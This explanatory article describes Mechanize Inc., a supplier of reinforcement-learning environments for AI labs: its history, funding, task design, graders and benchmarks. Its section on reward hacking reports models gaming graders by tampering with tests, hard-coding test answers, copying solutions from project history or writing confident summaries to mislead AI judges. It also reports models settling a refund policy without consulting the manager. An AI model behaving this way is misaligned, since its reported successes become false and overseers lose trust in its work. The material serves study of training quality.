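# Mechanize Inc.: what it builds and sells to AI developers

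## What Mechanize sells, and to whom

Mechanize, Inc. is a San Francisco company that builds simulated workplaces, called reinforcement learning (RL) environments, and sells them to AI developers. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, former researchers at the AI research group Epoch AI, announced the company in April 2025. Customers use the environments mainly for RL, a kind of training in which a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the developer's software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

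In *Introducing GBA Eval*, Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu (2026) describe the company's daily work as making environments "for evaluating and training LLMs" (large language models) with "top AI labs". They name no customers and keep the details of the commercial work confidential. Mechanize has announced no AI model of its own and no application for the public, and the *Mechanize* profile on the job site Welcome to the Jungle lists it as a business that sells to other businesses. In the summer of 2026 Google hired Besiroglu and more than ten of the engineers, but the company still exists.

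### Reinforcement learning in one small example

Suppose a function that finds the median of a list of numbers mishandles lists with an even number of entries. For the list 1, 2, 3, 10, it returns 3 instead of 2.5. A supplier can turn this bug into a training task.

Barber and Denain, in a survey of the trade for Epoch AI's newsletter, define a task as a prompt that sets an objective and a grader that determines whether, or how far, the model met it. The prompt here might be one sentence asking the model to fix the median function. The grader might be a handful of tests that call the function on various lists and compare the results with the correct answers. The environment consists of the actions the model can take and everything that determines their effects. In this example, it includes a copy of the program's files, a command line, and a working installation of the programming language.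 If the model deletes a file, the file stays deleted. Suppliers often deliver all this as a Docker container, a sealed package that holds software and everything it needs to run.

One complete try at the task is called an attempt, or a "rollout" in the technical literature. The model reads the file, changes a line or two, perhaps runs the function, and stops. The grader then runs its tests and returns a score, say 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.

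A single score gives the training software little information, so the lab has the model try the same task several times. If it makes eight attempts and three pass, the average score is 3/8, or 0.375. GRPO, one of the algorithms labs use for this kind of training, compares these attempts with one another. In a simplified version, it subtracts the average from each attempt's score, which gives +0.625 for each success and −0.375 for each failure. The software then changes the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, to make the steps in the three successful attempts more probable and those in the other five less probable. If all eight had passed or all eight had failed, every difference would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

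A lab repeats this over many tasks, hoping the model learns habits that carry over to other work, such as checking unusual cases, rather than just how to fix one function. For work with no single right answer, the grader can be a second AI model instead of a set of tests. It judges the result against a rubric, a written list of what to look for. Mechanize supplies the prompt, the environment and the grader, while the lab supplies the model and computing power and does the training.

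### The announcement of April 2025

In *Mechanize, Inc*, published on 17 April 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) promised virtual work environments, benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and training data, which together would "enable the full automation of the economy". The environments would include the parts of a job that a well-defined exam question leaves out, such as long assignments with no clear criterion of success, coordinating with other people, and changing priorities when interrupted.

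The founders tied this to several faults in the models of the time: they were unreliable, lost track of long material, handled images and other non-text inputs poorly, showed little ability to act on their own, and could not carry out a long plan "without going off the rails". The founders saw practice in more realistic settings as the remedy. According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, they found that existing environments lacked internet access, realistic software tools and any way for several AI agents to work together.

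Mechanize chose office work over, say, scientific puzzles because Barnett and colleagues expected most of the value of AI to come from ordinary labour. They expected less from "geniuses in a data center", a phrase that echoes AI companies' hope for machines that make great discoveries. They measured the potential market by total wages, which are around $18 trillion a year in the United States and around $60 trillion worldwide.

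Those totals are an upper limit on the wages that machines could replace at today's pay and output. The total value of automation could be higher, since the founders also expected new goods and services that nobody is now paid to make. The revenue of a company selling training tasks can't be estimated from the wage totals alone, because it depends on several shares that they don't determine. To illustrate with invented round numbers, if AI took over a tenth of American work, measured by wages, it would replace $1.8 trillion in pay. If employers switched because AI was cheaper and paid a fifth of the old wages for it, AI companies would receive $360 billion a year. If those companies spent 1 percent of that on environments from outside suppliers, the suppliers would share $3.6 billion. A supplier with a twentieth of that market would take in $180 million, or one hundred-thousandth of the total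 American wage bill.

However, a supplier can earn money before AI replaces any jobs, because its income depends on what labs spend on training now, and labs can spend heavily in the hope of later sales. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. That is a large sum for such a young industry, though it equals about one part in 18,000 of American wages.

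### What became of the three products

Environments became Mechanize's core business, according to The Decoder, and its work has so far concentrated on software engineering. Barnett and colleagues later added a line at the top of their announcement directing readers to an essay on how to fully automate that occupation. On its website, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026), the company says software engineering is its "current focus" and automating valuable work across the economy remains its long-term goal.

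Mechanize no longer seems to sell training data as a separate product, if it ever did. Yang and colleagues mention only environments when they describe what the company makes for labs. Labs can still get training data from these environments, because each time a model solves a task in one, the record of what it did is a worked example that the lab can train on.

Yang and colleagues regard benchmarks and RL environments as "essentially interchangeable". Without its last step, the update of the model, the median example is a test with a score. They add that, strictly, RL tasks form a subset of possible benchmarks. For example, a problem that every current model fails can be a good test item, but it is no use for RL, which needs better and worse attempts to compare. A lab that buys tasks from Mechanize can therefore also use some of them as private tests of its models, provided it keeps those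 out of training, since a score on a task the model has trained on may reflect little more than memory.

Mechanize also released a benchmark, GBA Eval, on 2 May 2026, along with a public leaderboard. The model must write an emulator from scratch, a program that makes a computer behave like a Game Boy Advance, Nintendo's 2001 handheld games console. The grader feeds recorded button presses to the model's emulator and to an established one, then compares their screen output.

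Yang and colleagues published GBA Eval to argue that public coding benchmarks understate what models can do in some cases and overstate it in others. Some benchmarks contain tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI found such tests in nearly 60 percent of the problems it examined from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of bug-fixing tasks. Other benchmarks are too easy to cheat, for instance because a model can look up the solution in the project's stored history. One could fairly object that careful grading takes too much effort to be practical, and GBA Eval is meant to show what that effort achieves. It also advertises what Mechanize can do, and the post about it invites engineers who would enjoy such work to apply for a job.

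GBA Eval is a narrow measure of models because it consists of a single long task, and Mechanize warns that a ranking on it may not match general skill at software engineering. A copy of the scores from June 2026, in CodeSOTA's *GBA Eval*, supports that warning. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with 53 percent. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 scored 49 percent, beating the larger and more expensive Claude models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which both scored 44 percent. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 7 percent and its Gemini 3.1 Pro 1 percent. Labs have since replaced the leading models on that list. Epoch AI includes GBA Eval among the benchmarks it follows, but it takes the results from Mechanize's own leaderboard, so its listing is not an independent check.

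### What a lab does with a task

Besides RL and measurement, labs use tasks for supervised fine-tuning. The lab collects successful attempts at a task and trains the model to imitate them step by step. One good attempt is enough, whereas RL needs several attempts that differ in quality and a grader that can reliably tell them apart. One supplier told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier lean towards fine-tuning, because large-scale RL is hard to set up and examples are easy to add to an existing training mix. Labs can also use successful attempts in mid-training, a stage between a model's first broad training on text and its final tuning.

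Customers nevertheless ask mostly for RL. An employee of one environment supplier told Barber and Denain that requests for RL outnumber requests for benchmarks by "perhaps 10-20x". This is one anonymous person's guess about one firm, which may or may not be Mechanize, and it covers what customers request, not how they use the tasks after delivery. When asked whether customers used the tasks for RL or to produce model answers, the founder of one such company said it would be "pretty hard to answer".

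That 10-to-20 ratio fits Mechanize's business, which consists mainly of selling environments, alongside one public benchmark. It also means that the company's sales depend on how labs choose to train. A lab that found a better method than RL would still want tests, but by this estimate tests are a small part of the demand.

### Founders, money and staff

All three founders came from Epoch AI, which Besiroglu had helped to found. Epoch tracks trends in AI and builds benchmarks, so the founders already had experience measuring models. Some of the best outside evidence on the trade in environments, including Barber and Denain's interviews, also comes from Epoch, although the two writers stress that the views are their own.

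Barnett and colleagues list Mechanize's first backers as Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub; the investor Daniel Gross; Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe; the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel; the AI researcher Sholto Douglas; and Marcus Abramovitch.

In April 2026 Mechanize announced that it had raised a further $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. Both figures appear in the address of a post on Mechanize's LinkedIn page, which SiliconANGLE links to. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*, a page that gathers company news, dates the announcement to 24 April and describes the valuation as post-money, meaning that it includes the new cash. On those terms the investors received about 1.8 percent of the company. The sources disagree about who invested. Distill Intelligence names Marco Mascorro, Adam D'Angelo and Devendra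 Chaplot, while SiliconANGLE names Friedman, Collison and Patel. The last three all backed Mechanize in 2025, so SiliconANGLE may have confused the two groups of investors.

In early August 2026 SiliconANGLE, following Business Insider, reported that Google was in talks with Mechanize over a deal worth about $1.5 billion, under which Google would license the company's technology and hire some of its specialists. The licence would be non-exclusive, so Mechanize could keep selling to others. The sum is three times the April valuation, but the two are not directly comparable, because the deal would cover a licence and hiring, while the valuation was a price for shares.

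*谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Google had completed the hiring by 12 September. It also relies on Business Insider, and repeats the earlier $1.5 billion figure without confirming it as the final price. Besiroglu had worked at Google DeepMind since August, and the people who moved mainly worked on mid-training. Guive Assadi now runs Mechanize, and IT之家 expects it to continue with its remaining business. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* put the staff at 35 before the deal, so losing more than ten engineers leaves fewer than 25 people, unless the company has hired since.

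## How one task is designed, graded and checked

Each task at Mechanize belongs to one engineer, who thinks of it, builds the grader and checks the result, usually in about a week. Mechanize describes this routine for job applicants in *What working at Mechanize is like*. It wrote the page when it had around 35 staff, before Google hired part of the team, so some of the routine may have changed.

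The engineer writes little code by hand. Coding agents, AI models that can edit files and run programs, write the features and tests and read through the records of other agents' attempts. The engineer directs them and judges their work. Mechanize hires for this skill. Its *How we interview software engineers* describes a process in which candidates have three hours to build a web app, preferably with AI tools, and then spend an hour answering questions about the code. Mechanize measures productivity by the number of tasks an engineer ships each month, which rewards speed. It also reviews every submitted task, which should catch some of the mistakes engineers make by rushing.

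### From an idea to a prompt

Mechanize keeps its commercial tasks confidential, so an invented one illustrates the stages here. Suppose an application takes bookings for a chain of tennis courts, and customers can't yet cancel online. The model is prompted to add cancellations with refunds, follow the conventions of the existing code, and put any questions to the product manager, played by a second AI model in a chat window. The prompt leaves out what should happen when someone cancels an hour before the game. The project's files include terms of service that mention a late-cancellation policy without explaining it. The second model has been given the policy (late cancellers get credit instead of money) but reveals it only if asked.

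An engineer would normally build such a task around a specific, known weakness in current models. Mechanize thinks almost anything people struggle to get coding agents to do could become a task, but it finds this approach more efficient. It also prefers tasks that are hard for several reasons at once. Here the model has to notice the open question, ask about it, follow the conventions and handle the payments correctly.

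New hires tend to make their tasks too easy, because they underestimate what an agent can do by trying something, seeing the result and trying again many times. The company advises taking the first idea and making it "ten times harder". By that standard, the tennis task is probably too easy for today's best models. A real version might add recurring bookings, several payment providers and a manager whose first answer contradicts the terms of service.

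### Tests and AI judges

Mechanize's graders usually combine software tests with a rubric for an AI judge. In the tennis example, one test could cancel a booking a week ahead, then check that the customer got a refund and that the court is free again. Another could cancel an hour ahead and check that the customer got the credit. The application's existing tests would show whether the new feature broke anything else.

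Good tests give the same result on the same code every time, but they depend on details of the interface. Suppose a test cancels booking 42 by sending a request to the address /bookings/42/cancel. A model that chose /cancellations/42 would fail even if its feature worked. The engineer can prevent this by writing the address into the prompt, along with the field names and the date format. The prompt then reads like a specification, and the model no longer makes the design decisions that the task was partly meant to test. This is why Mechanize says that tests make prompts "overly prescriptive".

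An AI judge can read the code and find the address. It can also check work that tests handle badly, such as whether the model asked the manager about late cancellations or updated the documentation properly. METR's *Research Update* (2025) uses documentation as its example of work that is hard to score automatically, because it is ordinary prose with no fixed structure. But an AI judge may score the same work differently on different runs.

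This is fairly rare when rubrics are well written. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 scored each of 200 rubric items five times. It gave mixed verdicts on 2 percent of the items written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9 percent of those written by a weaker model, Qwen3-32B. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2 percent of items. Both papers used rubrics made up of small, self-contained items.

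However, a judge can be consistently wrong. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of 18 models with human labels. On coding work, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4 out of 100 for accuracy, with satisfied and unsatisfied items weighted equally. The human reference score was only slightly higher, at 90.5. If a judge were right 89.4 percent of the time on each of ten items, and its errors were independent, it would get all ten right only about a third of the time. Newer models may well do better.

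In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) argues that no existing grader is cheap, faithful to what people want and hard to exploit. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only a small part of what people want. AI judges cover more, but a model can learn to exploit them as it improves, and expert human review costs too much to use at scale. Mechanize's mixture of tests and an AI judge covers more than tests alone, but the part that depends on the judge is easier to exploit.

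### Code that passes the tests and fails review

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how much tests can miss. It took solutions that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, where tests alone decide the score, and asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest whether they would accept them. Maintainers decide which changes go into an open-source project. The four reviewed 296 changes, nearly all of which had passed the tests, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

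The maintainers did not know who had written each change, and METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers would have accepted only 68 percent of those, so their judgment was noisy. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 percent becomes a score of 50 percent.

Even after that adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the tests' scores (standard error 2.7 points). The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected code was merely verbose or ignored the project's standards, but some broke other parts of the program or did not fix the original problem.

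METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each had only one try, while a human developer would revise after a review, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figure of one half may not hold for current models. The weak tests are still a problem for training, because a model trained on such tests alone gets full marks for code that a maintainer would send back. METR did not try rubrics, so the study does not establish that Mechanize's mixture would close the gap. It does show that real maintainers often objected to code because it ignored conventions, which is one of the faults Mechanize wants its graders to catch.

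### Sorting the failures

Once a grader works, the engineer runs frontier models on the task many times and studies the transcripts. Mechanize expects every task to come with a detailed explanation of why models fail at it, so that a low score reflects a weakness in the model rather than a mistake by the task's designer.

In the tennis example, the model might refund every late canceller in full without asking the manager or telling her afterwards. Mechanize likes to see this kind of failure, in which the model settles an important question alone and in a way its users would not have approved. It also likes to see models ignore conventions, for example by writing "Cancel booking" straight into the page when the application keeps all such text in translation files.

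Other failures are caused by the grader. One example Mechanize gives is a test that relies on a parameter name the model couldn't have guessed. Such a test might request the list of cancelled bookings with a parameter named "state" when the model had reasonably named it "status" and nothing in the files pointed to either. In another of Mechanize's examples, the prompt told the model to push its work to the main branch. The model made its own copy of the repository and pushed to the main branch there, but the grader checked only the original and gave a zero. A clearer prompt would easily fix this, but someone has to read the transcript to learn that the zero wasn't caused by bad code.

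Such faults are common in public benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model could not solve consistently. Of these, 59.4 percent were flawed: 35.5 percent had tests that demanded particular implementation details, and 18.8 percent had tests for features that the description never mentioned. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never names, so many valid solutions crash immediately. Because OpenAI chose problems that a model had struggled with, the 59.4 percent figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The roughly 82 flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the full 500. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* put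 the share of broken tasks there at about 30 percent.

It can be hard to decide how much a model should infer. In the second audit, OpenAI's reviewing agents had access to the project's files, because nearby code often resolves an ambiguity in the prompt. In the tennis task, the terms of service resolve it. Without them, refunding everyone would arguably be a sensible reading of a plain request, and a score of zero would be unfair.

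Mechanize says that quality assurance takes more time than any other stage. First versions of graders are often inconsistent, unfair, incomplete or wrong. The engineer has to correct them one after another, waiting each time for long attempts to finish.

### How hard a task should be

A fair task can still be useless for training if it is too hard or too easy. GRPO, the algorithm that compares attempts at the same task, gives each attempt a relative score:

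relative score = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. In the median example, with three successes in eight attempts, it is about 0.48, so each success scores +1.29 and each failure −0.77. Equal rewards still give every attempt a score of zero. (The standard deviation is then zero too, so the software adds a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.)

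A model therefore learns nothing from a hard task until at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assume 64 attempts per task in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*.

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 47% | 72% |
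| 2% | 15% | 73% | 92% |
| 3% | 22% | 86% | 98% |

Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. These thresholds differ, since one success in 128 is a rate of only 0.8 percent. A single trial run also gives only a rough estimate of a task's pass rate. A task with a true pass rate of 1 percent would meet the one-in-64 standard nearly half the time, while a task at 2 percent would miss it about a quarter of the time.

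When the pass rate is just above zero, training depends heavily on luck. If one attempt in 64 succeeds, it gets a relative score of +7.9 and each failure gets −0.13, so that one attempt largely determines what the model learns from the task. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes the training signal as noisiest at pass rates near zero for this reason.

A pass rate of zero may mean the task is impossible. The Qwen Team found that tasks with no successful attempts were badly made much more often than tasks with high pass rates. One founder told Barber and Denain that a supplier should avoid tasks with a zero pass rate unless a person has solved them without seeing the answer. In its *Software Engineer* job advert, Mechanize asks for a sense of what makes a task "informative versus merely difficult".

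Labs may still want some tasks that a model never passes, because the model can learn to solve them as it trains on easier ones. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0, 5 and 30 percent, and discarding a task once its pass rate reaches about 70 percent. A task at 70 percent still gives a signal, because a group of 64 attempts will almost certainly contain both successes and failures. Labs would probably drop it because the computing power would be more useful on a harder task. Pass rates also vary by model, and Mechanize can calibrate a task only on models it has access to, while a customer may be training a stronger one that passes the task more often.

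### Why buyers worry most about reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. In the tennis example, a model might find the test files and write code that returns the right answers only for the bookings in those tests. It might also copy a finished version of the feature from the project's version history, or write a summary so confident that the judge overlooks what is missing.

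Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently ranked resistance to this as the most important quality of a task. A grader that wrongly fails good work discourages a correct approach, while one that rewards a trick makes the trick more common, and the model may carry the habit into other tasks. The danger is greatest on hard tasks, where the trick may be the only "success" in the group and so receive the +7.9. Auriel W, who has done RL work on Google's Gemini models, writes in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* that faulty environments can ruin a training run and lead the lab to discard the supplier's work. Auriel W's rule of thumb is that an environment that itself fails more than 5 percent of the time needs fixing before anyone blames the model.

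The Qwen Team's data show why one round of repairs is not enough. The team had already removed later changes from the stored project histories and cut off internet access for tasks that did not need it. After these repairs, attempts that tampered with the tests or the grader succeeded less often than average, but attempts that retrieved existing solutions succeeded 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for all attempts. The team then added a filter for bad tasks and a monitor that watched how the model worked. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of problems that the model solved by hacking fell from 28.6 to 0.6 percent, while the share it solved without hacking rose from 40 to 61 percent.

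### What outsiders can't check

Mechanize claims that careful quality assurance sets its tasks apart from "public benchmarks scraped from open-source repositories". OpenAI's audits support the criticism of public benchmarks, but only the company's word supports the claim that its own tasks are better. Mechanize shows no sample tasks on its homepage, and it has not published how often its graders fail good work or pass hacked solutions, or how often its AI judges agree with people. It gives engineers feedback on every task they submit, but does not state how many people review each one. OpenAI used at least five engineers per problem in its audits. GBA Eval, the company's public benchmark, compares screen output, so it cannot be used to judge the quality of the rubrics or the simulated colleagues.

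Customers can judge the tasks better than outsiders can, because they can read the transcripts of their own training runs. An audit of a fairly small sample would help outsiders. If independent engineers examined 100 randomly chosen tasks and found no faults, the true share of faulty tasks would very probably be below 3 percent.

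## Why software engineering came first

In April 2025 Mechanize promised to simulate office work in general. Six weeks later Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, focused on one occupation. They began with the puzzle that AI models already beat most human engineers at narrow coding tasks, yet anyone who used a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code had to keep it "on a very short leash". The models needed this supervision even though they had trained on more data than a person meets in a lifetime.

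The founders accept that today's learning algorithms are much less efficient than the human brain, but they don't expect a cleverer algorithm to solve the problem. They think AI's history shows that simple methods outperform hand-designed ones when given enough computing power and data, so they attribute the weakness mainly to missing data. Nobody could have trained GPT-4 on only the text that existed in 1980, however much computing power they had, and the founders thought software engineering similarly lacked the necessary data in 2025. The internet holds a great deal of finished code but far fewer records of the work behind it.

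The founders' remedy is for a lab to train the model first on examples of professionals doing the job, then with RL in environments that capture more of the job's complexity. Starting with examples means the model sometimes succeeds once RL begins, and RL can then use computing power to improve its skill. The founders admit that RL in 2025 tended to produce models that were good at the tasks they had practised and poor at others. They expected richer and more varied environments to fix this, and eventually to produce models that learn on the job from their own successes and failures. If that happens, labs will need far fewer custom environments, which would shrink the market for Mechanize's own product.

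In a later essay, the founders compare AlphaGo Zero, which could only play Go, with GPT-3, which could write essays and code although it used less computing power. They attribute the difference in abilities mainly to training data. But the two systems also differed in design and training method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of data and is suggestive at best.

Software suits the product for practical reasons too. A grader can run code, and many projects already have tests that check a proposed change. The engineer's workplace (files, a command line, a chat window) is itself software, so a supplier can copy much of it into a container, which would be much harder to do with a hospital ward. Erdil and colleagues stress, however, that tests cover only the part of the work that is easy to grade. It's harder to grade whether an agent understood a customer who had no full specification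 in mind, wrote code that others can maintain, or avoided early decisions that are hard to reverse.

### Among the first jobs and the last

Erdil and colleagues expected AI to write the vast majority of code soon, but they didn't expect most engineers to lose their jobs immediately. Compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, already produce nearly all machine code, and the profession survived. A web developer in 2000 had to write a lot of code for an endlessly scrolling page, while one in 2025 could often import it with a single line. Employment of software engineers grew over those 25 years. The founders expected AI to shift engineers' time in a similar way, towards deciding what an application should do, planning features, testing, and coordinating teams.

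Full automation is a much higher bar, because it means a technology company no longer needs anyone with software expertise. The founders think this would take a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that can do nearly everything a person can do at a computer. They expect AI to have taken over a large share of other office jobs by then. Software engineering could therefore be one of the last office jobs that AI fully automates, even if it is one of the first that AI starts to automate.

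The second half of this claim depends on how broadly one defines the job. Accountants and lawyers also deal with vague requests and difficult colleagues, and a system that could completely replace engineers could probably replace accountants and lawyers at about the same time. Engineers would be replaced later only if other office jobs involve less open-ended work, and the founders offer no evidence of that. The claim is favorable to Mechanize's business because it implies a market that opens early and lasts a long time.

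### Replication training

Three weeks later the founders proposed a way to produce tasks in bulk. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) call it replication training, because the model has to rebuild an existing program. GPT-3, released in 2020, could handle many tasks without special training for each, because OpenAI had trained it on a huge and varied body of text. The founders predicted that RL would make a similar jump once labs trained on thousands of varied environments instead of a few.

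Suppose the program is a small tool that encrypts files with a password. The supplier writes a detailed specification of the tool and keeps the original as a reference. The model writes its own version from the specification. The grader runs both versions on the same several hundred files and passwords, and the model succeeds if the two outputs match for every file. Nobody has to work out the right answers in advance, because the original program supplies them. Barnett and colleagues suggest starting with command-line tools and moving on to websites, professional software and games.

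A long replication task exercises several skills that models of the time lacked. The model has to read long instructions accurately, follow them exactly, notice and repair its own earlier mistakes, and keep up the quality of its work over a project that might take a person months. It also can't stop at something that only looks finished, because the comparison will show that it isn't.

Barnett and colleagues concede that thorough tests still take a lot of engineering, and that engineers seldom need an exact copy of existing software except when they move a program to a new system or replace an old one. They doubt that replication training would lead to full automation, because a model could become excellent at building from a precise design and still be poor at management and open-ended planning. They see the training as a step toward some later method. Their comparison with GPT-3 has another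 weakness, because ordinary web text needed relatively little preparation, whereas every program needs a specification and a set of tests.

Mechanize has not disclosed how much of its commercial work uses this method. Its GBA Eval emulator test closely resembles a replication task. Its newer tasks use rubrics and simulated colleagues to cover skills that replication leaves out.

### Ten thousand years of tasks

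Barnett and colleagues also estimated how much practice RL would need. They started from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, which trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. They assumed that a person would need five minutes for each:

600,000 × 5 minutes = 3 million minutes = 50,000 hours ≈ 5.7 years

The founders round this to six years. The RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. To match the computation frontier labs use for pretraining, a model's first broad training on text, RL would need about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times as many. With the same computation per hour of task time, that would require about 6,000 years of task time. The founders put their estimate on the order of 10,000 years because they don't know how future training will differ.

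The answer depends on the group size, which is the number of attempts a model makes at the same task in one training step. If labs made groups four times as large and changed nothing else, the same computing power would cover only 1,500 years of task time. A larger model would use more computing power on each attempt, which would also reduce the number of tasks needed.

The six years are continuous, with no nights or weekends off. Counted in working years of 2,080 hours (52 forty-hour weeks), DeepSeek-R1's problems represent about 24 years, and a thousand times as many problems represent about 24,000. Barnett and colleagues compare their total with Windows Server 2008 and the game Grand Theft Auto V, which they say took on the order of 10,000 years of human effort each. If those are working years, the target equals two or three such projects rather than one.

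A small company could supply little of this, according to a rough calculation that is not Mechanize's own. Suppose 25 engineers each finish one task a week for 50 weeks, and each task would take a person 40 hours to solve. Mechanize's engineers do take roughly a week to make a task, but the 40 hours is a guess. Together the engineers would produce 1,250 tasks a year, containing 50,000 hours, or about 24 working years, of task time. At that rate they would need a thousand years to reach the target.

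The result is very different for longer tasks. If each of the 1,250 tasks would take a person a year, about 20 such companies could reach 24,000 working years in one year. An engineer could hardly invent and check a year-long project every week, which would explain why the founders wanted to start from programs that already exist.

### How well models rebuild programs

In 2026 Epoch AI and METR released MirrorCode, a benchmark that closely resembles replication training but is meant to measure models rather than train them. It contains 25 programs, including compression tools and software for biologists. According to Epoch AI, the model can run the original program and read its documentation, but it can't see the source code or use the internet. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, about a third of these tests are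 hidden from the model, so it can't pass by storing a table of answers.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* gives the example of gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt nearly all of it in 14 hours, at a cost of $251. Its best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, which counts as a failure because MirrorCode requires all of them. The remaining test concerned a rarely used command for editing dates.

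Opus 4.7 led the launch results with 56 percent, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, and every model failed on the most complex programs. Anthropic has since released stronger models. Epoch's current leaderboard drops the small programs and allows far more computing power for most of the rest, so its scores can't be compared with the launch figure. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), a related test in which models rewrite working programs in another language, has more recent results. On 29 October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 69.8 percent, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon (68.2) and GPT-6 Astra (67.7). Sonnet took an average of three hours and 20 minutes per test and cost about $46.

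Memorisation complicates all such results. The MirrorCode programs are open source, so the models have probably seen them in training. However, models solved several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they seemed to have memorised, so Epoch AI concluded that memorisation doesn't explain most of the results. The problem is more serious in replication training, because a supplier that relies on well-known public software may be rewarding the model for recalling code instead of working it out.

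### Working code that doesn't fit

A replication grader checks only what a program does. An engineer on an existing project must also write code that the other engineers will accept, and models are noticeably worse at that. Snorkel AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, measures the difference in *Senior SWE-Bench*, a set of 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects. A solve is "basic" if the code works, and "tasteful" if it also satisfies a rubric, avoids needless code, follows the project's conventions and compares reasonably well with an expert's solution.

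The leaderboard in late November 2026 included these results. The last column follows from the other two.

| Model | Code works | Code works and fits | Working solutions that don't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 44% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4% | 27.7% | 51% |

Snorkel AI (2026) reported that Opus 5 tied with two other models for first place in July. Opus 5.5 produces working code no more often than Opus 5 did, but more of that code fits the project, so the gap between code that works and code that also fits is narrowing, at least from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Grading errors may account for some of the remaining gap. Two older AI models judge quality, and a single wrong judgment can fail a good solution, although Snorkel set lenient thresholds and checked them against human reviewers.

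Snorkel also partly addresses the problem of overly prescriptive prompts. One of its bug reports is 549 characters long and reads like a message from a colleague, while a SWE-Bench Pro prompt it shows for comparison has 5,888 characters. For new features, an AI agent reads each submitted solution and adapts the tests to it, following an expert's instructions. In the tennis example, such an agent would find the address the model had chosen for cancellations and test that one.

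Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, reports similar weaknesses in *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026). The company says models still struggle to infer what users want and to respect unwritten constraints. Opus 5.5 leads the benchmark with 45.5 percent. This supports the founders' diagnosis of May 2025, but it doesn't show whether Mechanize has helped fix these weaknesses. Neither MirrorCode nor Senior SWE-Bench is a Mechanize product, and because Mechanize doesn't name its customers, outsiders can't link any model's score to its tasks.

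### Who should make the tasks

If what is missing is knowledge of how professionals work, a supplier needs people who have it. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argued in *Sweatshop data is over* that AI developers had outgrown the cheap labelling used to train early chatbots and image generators, often done by workers who earned a few dollars an hour. In their view, developers wanted interactive software instead of fixed datasets, and full-time specialists instead of contractors. A simple test can show that a server runs, but an infrastructure engineer also knows whether it will survive a failure, resist an attack and handle ten times the traffic. Someone has to build that knowledge into the task.

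Software may also have come first because a company of software engineers already employs experts in the field, though the founders don't give this reason. To simulate legal work to the same standard, the company would have to hire lawyers and teach them to build environments, or pair them with engineers.

Billy Perrigo, a technology correspondent at TIME, disputed the essay's title in *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?* (2025), though he agreed that the big money had moved to expert data. Milagros Miceli, who studies data workers at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, told him that the number of data workers was not falling: "Quite the opposite." Many now check whether AI models work as intended, and Miceli said these were the same people who had previously labelled data and moderated content. Meta and TikTok also still relied on thousands of contractors to remove harmful material. Perrigo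 had earlier reported that some of Meta's moderators in Kenya earned as little as $1.50 an hour.

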